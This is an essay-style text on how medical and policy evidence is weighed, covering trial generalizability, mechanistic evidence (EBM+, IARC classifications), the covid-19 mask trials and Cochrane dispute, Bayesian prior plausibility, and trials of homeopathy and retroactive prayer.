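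The best answer to the Kenyan result may be work by Banerjee, Duflo and others with the Indian charity Pratham, whose method groups children by what they can already do instead of by age. Volunteers had achieved large gains with this method outside school hours. When the researchers tried it with ordinary government teachers in two states, the teachers mostly didn't adopt it. The team redesigned the program and ran new trials. In Haryana, where schools set aside an hour a day and government supervisors supported the teachers, language scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. They rose by 0.70 in Uttar Pradesh, but the program there still depended on Pratham, whose own people ran intensive camps in the schools.

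#### Bates and Glennerster's four steps

Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, who both worked at J-PAL, think the usual question of whether a study "generalizes" is too crude. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle*, they propose splitting it into four:

1. What chain of events is supposed to lead from the program to the outcome?
2. Do local conditions fit that chain?
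3. How strong is the evidence that people generally respond in the way it requires?
4. Can a local organization carry the program out well?

Their example is a Kenyan program that told teenage girls how much more common HIV was among older men. In the following year, pregnancies by older men fell by more than 60%. Rwanda was interested, so J-PAL staff checked the second step there. HIV was much rarer, and girls already overestimated how many men had it, so accurate figures might have made older men seem safer. After a few weeks of asking questions, and without a second trial, the staff were able to advise against copying the program.

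The World Bank's Development Impact blog applied the steps to a teaching program for rural Tanzania. The problem was the same as elsewhere and there was plenty of evidence on how to address it, but it seemed doubtful that local people could deliver the program. The sensible course was to look for another version of the same idea that they could deliver. The third step relies on trials from many places, while the others rely on local facts and an account of how the program works, which concedes much of what Cartwright had asked for. In *Will It Work Here?*, Michael Woolcock recommends case studies for collecting such local facts. In *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Deaton says that the two sides have learned from each other, "at least to an extent".

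#### How much replication helps

In its 2003 guide to evidence, the US Department of Education told schools to look for trials in more than one site, including "school settings similar to yours", but did not say what makes a setting similar. Success in two places is reassuring only if the two differ in ways that might affect the result and resemble the new place in ways that do affect it. Deaton and Cartwright recall Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns over hundreds of mornings to expect food from the farmer, until one morning he wrings its neck. To predict this, the chicken needed to know why farmers keep chickens, and more mornings of being fed would not have taught it that.

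Replication did help with "graduation" programs, which give very poor families an animal or other asset, training and support. Researchers tested similar versions in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, and found gains that mostly lasted everywhere except Honduras, where the chickens given to families died. A separate trial in southern India found no such gain, apparently because families in the control group were getting similar help from other sources. Bates and Glennerster would give a lot of weight to results like those from the six-country trials, but they reject the idea that a program needs a fixed number of replications before anyone expands it.

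Cash payments to families who send their children to school and clinics have an even longer record. Of 29 estimates of their effect on school attendance, 25 were positive, and the full set ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. Deaton and Cartwright think these programs work in many places because they require only a few conditions: parents who want money and don't much mind schooling or vaccination, schools and clinics within reach, and a government that cares enough to run the scheme. Santiago Levy, who created Mexico's program, has nevertheless said that such programs would obviously fail in many of the places that want them, some of which lack the clinics that families would have to visit.

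## Evidence about mechanisms

Levy could predict without a trial that cash payments would fail in places without clinics, by reasoning from how the payments work. Most versions of the evidence pyramid put this kind of reasoning in the bottom layer, and critics have long complained that this wastes good evidence. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading*, argues that people turned the Canadian Task Force's short 1979 list into an excuse for ignoring research on how diseases and drugs act in the body, along with everything else except randomized trials.

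That describes careless users of the hierarchy better than its founders. The 1992 manifesto kept a role for mechanisms in judging whether a trial's results apply to a patient, and a WHO panel later set aside trials of covid-19 antibodies on laboratory evidence alone. Both used mechanisms to interpret trials, but it is harder to say whether mechanistic evidence can also help to establish that a treatment works or that a substance does harm.

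### The Russo-Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson gave the best-known answer in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), where they argued that health scientists base causal claims on two kinds of evidence. Darby and Williamson stated the thesis precisely in *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality*: to establish that C causes E, one normally needs evidence both that C makes a difference to E and that a mechanism links them.

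Evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanisms each cover a weakness in the other. Carrying a lighter is correlated with having a stroke, but no mechanism leads from the lighter to the stroke, which is a reason to suspect confounding. Evidence of one mechanism is not enough either, because a second mechanism may cancel its effect. A drug might prevent ten deaths per 1,000 patients by lowering blood pressure and cause ten by damaging the kidneys. A laboratory could demonstrate both effects, but a doctor who knew only about the first would expect the drug to save lives.

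Both sides can find support in the history of childbed fever. In 1846, 11.4% of the mothers in the Vienna maternity clinic that trained doctors died, compared with 2.8% in the clinic that trained midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician there, concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from autopsies to the delivery room, and in 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The next year, 1.3% of the mothers in the doctors' clinic died. Many leading physicians still rejected his explanation, and handwashing became standard only after the germ theory of disease supplied a mechanism they could accept. The thesis fits this case well as a description of how scientists make up their minds, but it looks dangerous as advice, since mothers died while doctors waited. The philosopher Alex Broadbent argues in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) that refusing to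 infer a cause until someone has identified the mechanism is a bad method.

Defenders of the thesis answer that it requires evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not a full account of it. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, a plan for a new kind of review of face masks, accept that studies of correlation can sometimes provide this evidence indirectly, by making bias and confounding poor explanations of the result. This defends the thesis against the Semmelweis objection but limits its practical effect. If several large, well-run trials can meet both requirements by themselves, the thesis gives little reason to rate a drug with such trials differently, and it matters most where trials are few, flawed or impossible.

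### How EBM+ grades a mechanism

Brendan Clarke, Donald Gillies and Phyllis Illari joined Russo and Williamson to turn the thesis into a working method, which they called EBM+. It puts mechanistic studies on a par with studies of correlation instead of below them. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, 2018) is the program's handbook and includes a checklist for appraising such studies and GRADE tables with added entries for mechanisms. In outline, reviewers proceed as follows:

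1. They write down the proposed mechanism as a chain of specific features, such as "the drug reaches the tumor" and "the tumor's cells carry the receptor that the drug blocks".
2. They search for studies that test each feature. These may be laboratory experiments, scans, autopsies or animal studies, or interviews if the mechanism involves behavior.
3. They rate the evidence for each feature. Agreement between independent methods raises the rating, and gaps or conflicting results lower it.
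4. They grade the claim that a suitable mechanism exists, on a scale that runs from "established" down through "provisionally established" and "arguable" to "speculative", with further grades for claims that the evidence counts against.
5. They grade the correlation separately and combine the two. Since the causal claim needs both, it can be no better supported than the weaker one.

In a 2026 paper that Greenhalgh discusses, Illari and Russo themselves criticize the last step. They argue that reviewers cannot judge the correlation first and the mechanism afterwards, because anyone who designs a trial has already made assumptions about the mechanism.

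Greenhalgh's example is a British-led trial of folic acid for women who had already had a pregnancy with a neural tube defect such as spina bifida. Of the 27 affected pregnancies in the trial, 6 were in the groups that took folic acid and 21 in the groups that did not. The women started taking folic acid before they conceived, because the neural tube closes by about the 28th day of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. If they had started at their first antenatal visit, the trial would have found no effect, however many women it enrolled. A reviewer who checked only the randomization and blinding would have rated that trial as highly as the actual one.

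The same reasoning may explain some disappointing results for vitamin D. Most people in the large recent trials already had enough of it. If extra vitamin D helps only people who are short of it, those trials could not have detected the benefit. But the idea that only deficient people benefit is itself a claim about a mechanism, and a believer can always find some such claim to discount a negative trial. Greenhalgh concedes that reviewers still have no equivalent of GRADE for choosing between two mechanisms that look equally plausible.

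### Howick's two conditions

In *Exposing the Vanities* (2011), Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, argues that mechanistic reasoning isn't needed to establish a cause when there are high-quality controlled studies, and that it has more problems than its supporters assume. But he thinks it should count as evidence when those problems can be overcome.

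Howick had set out the conditions a year earlier with Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010). The chain of inference from the treatment to the outcome must be "not incomplete", and the reasoning must account for the mechanism's possible complexity. They chose the double negative because nobody has a complete account of any process in the body, but a chain can still connect the treatment to an outcome that patients care about without a missing link.

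Long chains seldom meet the first condition. If a chain has five links and each is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the whole chain has a 59% chance of holding. With ten links, the chance is 35%. The reasoning behind encainide and flecainide failed both conditions, because its last link was untested and the drugs had a second, lethal effect.

The approval of generic drugs is an example of good reasoning from mechanisms. A company that wants to sell a copy of an approved pill in the United States does not usually have to run a new trial of whether patients get better. It typically gives both versions to a few dozen volunteers and measures the drug in their blood. The FDA generally requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two versions' measurements to lie between 80% and 125%. The argument has few steps. The copy contains the same molecule and delivers about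 the same amount to the blood at about the same rate, so it should have the same effect. The argument also relies on trials of the original drug, which have already shown that it helps patients.

### Gaps, hidden pathways and good stories

Aronson (2016), in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, gives an example of what can happen when people skip the test. Benjamin Spock, who wrote a best-selling guide for parents, reasoned that a baby lying on its back might vomit and choke, so he advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Each step sounded sensible, but front-sleeping raises the risk of sudden infant death by a route Spock had not considered. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues calculated in 2005 that a pooled analysis of the studies available by 1970 would have shown the danger. They estimated that acting on it then might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths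 in Britain alone.

Aronson concludes that mechanisms can suggest hypotheses but that people must test those hypotheses before acting on them. This is stricter than the view he published earlier with Howick, and it would rule out acting on a mechanism even when no test is possible.

Using mechanisms to apply a result to a new place, as Levy did, is also difficult. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) describe four problems in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*. Knowledge of the mechanism is often incomplete, it may come from laboratory conditions that do not exist elsewhere, and mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. The fourth problem, which the philosopher Daniel Steel had already pointed out, is that the reasoning can be circular. Researchers have to study the mechanism in the new population to know that it is the same there, and if they can do that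 thoroughly, they may not need the original study. They can sometimes avoid this problem by checking only one link in the mechanism. J-PAL's staff did this in Rwanda, where they only had to ask girls how common they thought HIV was.

People also invent mechanisms easily. In 1980, the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave students two fictitious case histories about firefighters. For some students, the cases suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters, and for others that they make worse ones. Students who then explained the pattern in writing did so easily in either direction, and many still believed in it after the researchers told them the cases were made up.

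Supporters of EBM+ reply that the mechanistic evidence in these cases was weak, which is a reason to grade such evidence openly. Hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, fits their argument. Early in 2020 it blocked the coronavirus in monkey kidney cells in the laboratory, and doctors around the world began prescribing it. The virus enters those cells by a route that the drug disrupts, but it mostly uses another route in human lung cells, where other researchers soon found that the closely related drug chloroquine did not stop it. In the large British RECOVERY trial, 27.0% of hospital patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of those on usual care. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* attributes the poor record of old drugs against the new disease to weak mechanistic evidence and the testing of too many hypotheses.

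The reply is partly fair, since a reviewer following the EBM+ procedure might well have asked what kind of cells were in the dish. But a weak link in a proposed mechanism is much easier to see after a trial has failed, and nobody has shown that reviewers who grade mechanisms predict trial results better than those who do not.

### How IARC classifies carcinogens

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, has graded evidence about mechanisms for decades. It convenes working groups of scientists to judge whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. As with smoking, the groups have to make these judgments without trials.

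A working group first rates three bodies of evidence separately. Studies of cancer in humans and in laboratory animals each get a rating such as "sufficient", "limited" or "inadequate". Mechanistic evidence is "strong", "limited" or "inadequate", and the group looks in particular for ten key characteristics of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA, suppressing the immune system or causing chronic inflammation. The rules that IARC adopted in 2019 then combine the ratings roughly like this:

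| Evidence | Classification |
|---|---|
| Sufficient in humans | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Sufficient in animals, plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Two of these: limited in humans, sufficient in animals, strong mechanistic evidence involving human cells or tissues | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Only one of these: limited in humans, sufficient in animals, strong mechanistic evidence | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
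| None of these | Group 3, not classifiable |

Benzo[a]pyrene, a product of burning coal, tobacco and other organic matter, reached Group 1 with the help of its mechanism. Epidemiologists cannot isolate its effect, because people always inhale it with hundreds of other substances in soot, tar or smoke. In animals the evidence was sufficient, since it had caused tumors in many species. The mechanism then connected the animals to people:

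1. Enzymes in the body convert benzo[a]pyrene into a highly reactive compound, a diol epoxide.
2. This compound attaches itself to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA. Researchers have found the resulting damage in people who work with coal and tar.
3. When a cell copies the damaged DNA, it often puts a thymine where the guanine should be.
4. In 1996, Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues treated human cells with the diol epoxide and mapped where it attached to TP53, a gene that helps to prevent tumors. It favored three sites that are often mutated in lung cancer.

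In 2005 an IARC working group moved benzo[a]pyrene from "probably carcinogenic" to Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans". The most persuasive evidence is that the compound attaches to a gene at the same sites where that gene is mutated in real tumors. It could have attached anywhere along the gene, so this comparison could have counted against the hypothesis that it causes cancer. The EBM+ handbook uses benzo[a]pyrene as a worked example and compares its own method with IARC's.

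Evidence about mechanisms can also count against classifying a substance as carcinogenic. The sweetener saccharin causes bladder tumors in rats, and IARC once listed it as possibly carcinogenic. Researchers then found that saccharin causes these tumors by forming irritating crystals in rat urine, which differs in composition from human urine. In 1998 a working group moved saccharin to Group 3, the category for substances that can't be classified as to whether they cause cancer in humans.

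Some mechanisms are less clearly connected to cancer than benzo[a]pyrene's. In 2023 an IARC working group put PFOA, an industrial chemical once used to make nonstick coatings, in Group 1. There was only limited evidence that it causes cancer in people, specifically in the kidney and testicle. The group relied on animal studies and on signs that exposed people had weaker immune responses and changes in how their genes were regulated. Such changes can contribute to cancer, but less directly than a mutation in TP53. IARC's groups also reflect the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the risk, so Group 1 may include a weak carcinogen as well as tobacco.

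Drug regulators also use evidence of mechanisms, though less formally. *The use of evidence of mechanisms in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) lists uses including choosing doses, assessing harms and extending a license to new groups of patients.

### Masks in the covid-19 pandemic

The longest public dispute about mechanisms and trials has been over face masks. In March 2020 the WHO announced that covid-19 was not airborne. It did not recommend masks for the general public until June, partly, it said, because evidence from randomized trials in the community was lacking.

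#### What the laboratory evidence showed

How exhaled particles travel depends on their size. Ratnayake (2026), in *Mechanisms Matter*, puts the dividing line at about 100 microns, roughly the width of a hair. Larger droplets soon fall to the ground, while smaller particles, or aerosols, can float and fill a room. If disease spread mostly through droplets, wearing a mask close to a sick person would be enough, but if aerosols mattered, people would need a well-fitting mask for as long as they shared the air.

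Evidence for aerosol transmission accumulated quickly. After one choir practice in Washington State in March 2020, 53 of the 61 people present were confirmed or probable cases, many more than had been close to the singer who was ill. Nancy Leung and colleagues collected the breath of people with seasonal coronaviruses and found virus in the aerosols of 4 out of 10 people without a mask and none of the 11 who wore a surgical mask. With influenza, however, surgical masks did not clearly reduce the virus in aerosols. Gholamhossein Bagheri and colleagues later combined measurements of particles and mask leaks to calculate the worst-case risk of infection for someone facing an infected person who talks for an hour. The risk stayed below 30% if both wore surgical masks and was about 0.4% if both wore well-fitting respirators, which filter fine particles and seal against the face.

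This was good evidence that masks reduce the amount of virus a person breathes in or out. It could not show how many people would wear them properly, or whether they would take them off at home, where much of the spread happened.

#### What the trials found

The first mask trial of the pandemic randomly assigned 6,024 adults in Denmark to receive or not receive a recommendation to wear surgical masks outside the home. *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* reports an odds ratio for infection of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23), which is compatible with anything from nearly halving the odds to raising them by about a fifth. Only 46% of the mask group reported wearing masks as recommended. The trial also measured only whether masks protect the wearer, while *Face masks and COVID-19* stresses that masks on infected people protect everyone else.

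Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, tried to capture both effects by randomly assigning 600 whole villages in Bangladesh, with 342,183 adults. In half the villages, staff gave out free masks, and promoters stopped people in public and asked them to put one on. Mask-wearing rose from 13.3% to 42.3%. The main outcome was covid-like symptoms together with a positive antibody test.

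| Villages | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) |
| Surgical masks | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.00) |
| Cloth masks | 0.94 (0.78 to 1.10) |
| Surgical masks, people aged 60 and over | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.85) |

Abaluck and colleagues point out that surgical masks also filter better than cloth in the laboratory, but the trial hardly confirms this advantage because the intervals for the two types of mask overlap so much. The promotion also led people to keep their distance more often (29.2% of the time, up from 24.1%), so masks may not account for the whole benefit.

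Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, found a more serious problem, which was that staff knew which villages had masks and enrolled more people in them, 170,497 compared with 156,938 in the villages without. The villages with masks had 1,086 cases and those without had 1,106, so the difference in rates came almost entirely from the difference in enrolment. If the additional people were unusually unlikely to fall ill or report symptoms, they would have lowered the rate even if masks had no effect. They could explain the whole result only if they had almost no cases, and Chikina and colleagues accept that so large a difference may be unlikely. But a bias a fraction of that size would be enough to make the result inconclusive.

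A Norwegian trial had a clearer result, but on a weaker outcome, self-reported symptoms. Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues asked half of the participants to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks (*Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces*, 2024). About 9% of them reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12% of the others, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*. The trial found no clear effect on covid-19 itself. Everyone knew who was wearing a mask, and BMJ Group reported that the investigators acknowledged that mask-wearers may have avoided public places or that other people may have kept away from them.

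#### The Cochrane review

In January 2023, before the Norwegian trial, Cochrane updated its review of trials of masks, handwashing and similar measures. According to Cochrane's summary, the pooled relative risk for masks in the community was 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) for flu-like or covid-like illness and 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) for laboratory-confirmed infections. The reviewers rated both results as moderate-certainty evidence that masks probably make little or no difference, but wrote that bias in the trials and low use of masks prevented firm conclusions.

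Many commentators took this to mean that masks don't work. Tom Jefferson, the lead author, told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence that they make any difference". In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that interpretation inaccurate in *Statement on ‘Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses’ review* (2023). She said that the review had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, that the results were inconclusive, and that the review could not show whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. She apologized for the wording of the summary and wanted to change it. In June 2024, after discussions with the reviewers, Cochrane decided to leave it unchanged.

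Suppose a mask cuts the wearer's risk by 30% and does nothing for anyone else. If 42.3% of people wear masks in one group and 13.3% in the other, as in the Bangladesh trial, the relative risk between the groups will be 0.91. That is well inside Cochrane's interval for flu-like illness, so a review of such trials could easily miss a useful mask. If a mask cut the risk by half, the relative risk would be 0.84, at the edge of the interval. The trials therefore do not refute the laboratory work, but if mask use in the other trials was similar, they are hard to reconcile with the largest claims people made for ordinary masks.

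Halperin, Doron and colleagues (2024), in *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections*, argue that governments cannot justify a mandate that does not reduce infections, whether masks fail because of the material or because people don't wear them. They regard the observational studies as badly confounded and point out that Hong Kong had one of the world's highest covid-19 death rates for part of 2022 despite very strict mask rules. Some of them had promoted masks early in the pandemic. Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, a letter about the Danish trial, accuses health authorities of inconsistency for insisting on waiting for trials of hydroxychloroquine but not of masks.

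Evidence from Bangladesh gives some support to the point about behavior. When the government made masks compulsory in late May 2020, about half of the people observed in public were wearing one. A month later, only 26% were. But enforcement was weak, and none of these trials compared places with and without an enforced mandate. The comparison with hydroxychloroquine also leaves out that a drug can poison the patient, whereas a mask mostly causes discomfort.

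#### The call for EBM+

In *Adapt or die* (2022), Greenhalgh, David Fisman and colleagues argued that the pandemic had made the move to EBM+ more urgent. In their view, health authorities that waited for trials had undervalued what physicists and engineers already knew about aerosols. M. Hassan Murad, who had earlier proposed a new evidence pyramid, and Samer Saadi replied that evidence-based medicine had already adapted.

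Ratnayake makes a more specific argument about respirators. Cochrane pooled five trials that compared respirators with surgical masks and found no clear difference. In two of them, the investigators had assumed that the virus spread mainly through droplets, so they asked hospital staff to wear either kind only near patients who seemed ill or during risky procedures. If the virus was in the air throughout the ward, both groups were unprotected for much of the day, and the trials could hardly have shown which mask was better. Cochrane also merged the two respirator groups from a trial in Beijing hospitals. In that trial, 7.2% of staff who wore respirators for the whole shift had a respiratory illness, compared with 11.8% of those who wore respirators only for risky procedures and 17.1% of those who wore surgical masks throughout.

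Merging them did hide a comparison that the mechanism makes important. But the staff knew what they were wearing, and the figures above are based on symptoms. The order was reversed for laboratory-confirmed influenza, which occurred in 0.5% of the group that wore respirators all day and 0.2% of the surgical mask group, though there were only a handful of cases.

Adding evidence about mechanisms has not so far settled the argument over masks. Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence*, found 66 systematic reviews of masks with widely varying conclusions, drawing on about 300 studies, of which 26 were randomized trials. A 2024 review that Greenhalgh led, which included mechanistic evidence, judged the case for masks to be strong and consistent. Greenhalgh and Williamson are now working on a formal EBM+ review of masks. Since Greenhalgh has already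 reached a conclusion, critics may suspect that the method lets reviewers' existing views influence the result too much. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* addresses this worry and disputes the assumption that mechanistic studies are more open to bias than trials. A single filtration experiment may be no more open to bias than a trial, but reviewers still have to choose which of many mechanisms to consider.

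### When mechanistic evidence has earned trust

The cases in which relying on mechanisms turned out well have several of these features in common:

- Researchers have tested every link up to the outcome that matters. Those who trusted the antiarrhythmic drugs had not tested the last one.
- The evidence comes from people, or from human cells of the right kind, under realistic conditions. Hydroxychloroquine had been tried in the wrong cells.
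- Somebody has looked for other pathways that could cancel or reverse the effect, as nobody did for babies sleeping on their fronts.
- The mechanism has passed a test that it could have failed, like the match between benzo[a]pyrene's damage and the mutations in lung tumors.
- The chain is short, or it extends a result that trials have already established, as with generic drugs.

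## Theory and prior plausibility

Before anyone runs a trial, a treatment with a well-tested mechanism is far more likely to work than one that could work only if much of chemistry were wrong. Rankings of evidence mostly ignore this difference because they grade how researchers carried out a study. Two equally well-run trials get the same grade even if one tested a new version of a common painkiller and the other tested prayer. Critics object that a positive result from the prayer trial deserves much less trust, and a short calculation supports them.

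### What one positive trial is worth

Bayes's theorem is a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It needs a prior, which is the probability of the claim before the evidence came in. Suppose a trial has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a positive result if the treatment works, and a 5% chance of a positive result if it doesn't. If the prior is *p*, the probability that the treatment works after one positive trial is

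0.80*p* / (0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

Suppose researchers test 100,000 treatments, of which 1 in 1,000 works. Their trials give positive results for 80% of the treatments that work and 5% of those that don't. That produces 80 true positives and 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.6% of the positive results are right. If half of the treatments work, the same trials produce 40,000 true positives and 2,500 false ones, so about 94% of the positive results are right.

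A positive result multiplies the odds by 16 (0.80 divided by 0.05) whatever the prior was, so repeated success can rescue an unlikely claim.

| Prior | After one positive trial | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 63 million | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 240,000 |

The table's figures hold only if the trials go wrong by chance alone, and independently of each other. If poor blinding or selective reporting raises the false-positive rate to 20%, each positive trial multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 4, and three of them raise its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 6%. If all the trials share the same flaw, running more of them may add almost no evidence.

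### Homeopathy

Homeopaths treat illness with substances diluted many times and shaken at each step. A common strength, 30C, means thirty successive 100-fold dilutions, which leave about one molecule of the original substance in 10<sup>60</sup>. A patient would have to drink about 15,000 times the mass of the Sun to expect to swallow a single molecule of it.

Researchers have nevertheless run several hundred randomized trials of homeopathy, and many were positive. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment* (Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed six meta-analyses of placebo-controlled trials. All five that pooled their full set of trials favored homeopathy. Four also reported a result for high-quality trials alone, and in three of them the benefit remained significant. Hamre and colleagues rated the evidence for individually chosen remedies "high" under GRADE. Their affiliations include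 an American homeopathic standards body, but the rating doesn't depend only on their sympathies, because GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating don't include a conflict with chemistry.

Other reviewers were more cautious about the quality of the same literature. In *Randomised placebo-controlled trials of individualised homeopathic treatment*, Mathie, Lloyd and colleagues (2014) rated the risk of bias as high in 20 of 32 trials and uncertain in the other 12, though they counted three of those 12 as reliable evidence. In *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment*, Mathie, Ramparsad and colleagues (2017) found that standard remedies had a small benefit overall but no significant benefit in the three trials they considered reliable.

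*Against all odds*, a critical review of homeopathy, describes the best-known comparison. In 2005, Aijing Shang and colleagues matched 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional medicine for similar disorders. In the larger and better trials, the odds ratio was 0.88 for homeopathy (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.19) and 0.58 for conventional medicine (0.39 to 0.85), where a figure below 1 favors the treatment. The homeopathy result came from only eight trials. Rainer Lüdtke and Lex Rutten later pooled all 21 of the better homeopathy trials, whatever their size, and got 0.76 (0.59 to 0.99), which is just statistically significant.

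The answer from the trial results alone depends on where a reviewer draws the line between good and bad trials. The decision is easier for anyone who also considers the chemistry, because ordinary bias explains the positive results much better than a new law of nature does. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues found in 2022, for example, that nearly 38% of registered homeopathy trials had gone unpublished. Ioannidis has argued that in a field with no real effects to find, the average reported effect measures the field's bias. If homeopathy is such a field, its trials show how large an apparent benefit flawed methods can produce, which is a reason for caution about small, poorly run trials of ordinary drugs too.

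### A prayer said years too late

*Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes* (Leibovici, 2001) tested a claim even less plausible than homeopathy. In July 2000 Leibovici, an Israeli physician, took the records of all 3,393 adults found to have bloodstream infections at a hospital between 1990 and 1996. He randomly divided the patients into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for the recovery of one group, years after the patients had left the hospital or died.

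In the prayer group, 28.1% of patients had died, compared with 30.2% of the others, a difference chance could easily explain. But the prayer group had shorter hospital stays (P = 0.01) and fevers (P = 0.04), where P is the probability of a difference at least that large if the prayer had no effect. The paper concluded that doctors should consider such prayer for clinical practice.

Leibovici's trial of retroactive intercessory prayer appeared in the *British Medical Journal*'s Christmas issue, which traditionally carries jokes, but many readers answered it seriously. In *Effect of retroactive intercessory prayer*, a collection of letters, Thornett, Hettiaratchy and Hemsley (2002) pointed out that the typical lengths of stay and fever hardly differed between the groups, and that a few very long stays among the controls might account for the result. Leibovici replied that such faults were beside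 the point, since the next study might have none. He asked whether anyone should believe a methodologically correct study of something completely outside the scientific picture of the world. He argued that if the prior is "infinitesimally low", a trial can't really change it and nobody should run one.

Michael Brownnutt, a physics student, objected in the same collection that a physicist's job is to overturn accepted laws, so physical impossibility is never a reason to throw out a result. In 2011, an experiment in Italy produced such a result when it appeared to show particles called neutrinos traveling faster than light. The measurement was far too precise for chance to explain, but most physicists still expected a mistake. The team did not discard the result. It published the data and kept checking its equipment until it found a loose cable.

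The reviewers who pooled ten trials of prayer for Cochrane were less careful with Leibovici's, the largest of them. According to Gøtzsche's later *Praying for others to cure diseases?*, they never mentioned that Leibovici had randomized the patients years after their outcomes. In *Divine intervention?*, Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) criticize the Cochrane review for mixing theology with science and for concluding that prayer merits more research. They think a significant result should count for less in a trial of prayer or homeopathy than in a trial of an anti-inflammatory drug that resembles drugs already known to work.

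### Science-based medicine

David Gorski, a surgeon, and Steven Novella, a neurologist, want to build this principle into medicine. According to Pulse's *Trials of complementary therapies ‘testing magic’*, they call their position "science-based" as opposed to "evidence-based" medicine and consider trials of treatments such as homeopathy unethical. Novella (2014), in *Researching Magic*, defines plausibility as the best estimate, given all the scientific evidence, of how likely a treatment is to work. He argues that trials of very implausible treatments rarely find anything useful but regularly produce false positives, which then prompt larger and more expensive trials. Sellers can also cite the research as a sign that the treatment is respectable. Novella says the US government's center for alternative medicine has spent billions of dollars this way without finding anything useful.

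Ernst (2026), in *Testing the implausible*, proposes a less absolute rule, under which a highly improbable treatment must first show a convincing effect in the laboratory. This would save money and spare patients, but it would give great power to whoever judges what is improbable.

Doctors have badly misjudged how plausible a theory was. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused stomach ulcers. Most specialists blamed acid and stress, and many believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984, and his stomach became inflamed. In a trial he published in 1988, ulcers came back within a year in 21% of patients who had cleared the infection and 84% of those who had not. An American expert panel did not recommend antibiotics until 1994.

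The theorem does not justify that delay. A specialist who gave the idea a 1 in 100 chance should have reached 72% after two good trials. But a specialist who gave it no chance could never have changed their mind, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Priors can also be too high, as they were for the heart drugs encainide and flecainide and for Scared Straight. All of these mistaken priors rested on incomplete knowledge of the body or of teenagers, while the prior against homeopathy rests on chemistry that people confirm every day in laboratories and factories. The case for letting a prior outweigh a well-run trial is much stronger when the prior has that kind of support.

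Even a trial of an implausible treatment can be worth running if many people already use the treatment. Novella's own example of an implausible idea is the "liberation procedure" for multiple sclerosis, in which doctors widen veins that drain the brain. Decades of research had indicated that multiple sclerosis is a disease of the immune system, but thousands of patients paid for the operation. A skeptic's low prior would hardly have persuaded its inventor, Paolo Zamboni, but in 2017 he and his colleagues published a randomized trial that found the procedure largely ineffective.

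### Does randomizing deserve its special status?

Using 5% in the calculation assumes that the trial's error rate is what its statisticians say it is. Advocates of trials often justify this by claiming that randomizing makes the groups alike in every respect, known and unknown. In *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine*, the philosopher of science Worrall (2007) rejects this claim because researchers randomize once rather than indefinitely often, and any single division may be badly unbalanced on something nobody has thought of. The list of possible factors is endless, so some imbalance may be likely. If 100 unrelated factors each had a 5% chance of a marked imbalance, the chance of at least one would be over 99%. Worrall thinks imbalances of this kind explain Leibovici's result.

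Worrall accepts one argument for randomizing, that it stops doctors from steering certain patients into one group. But he considers it only one way to keep doctors from making that choice. In his view, the best anyone can do is compare groups that match on every factor that background knowledge suggests might affect the outcome, and randomizing adds nothing to such a comparison.

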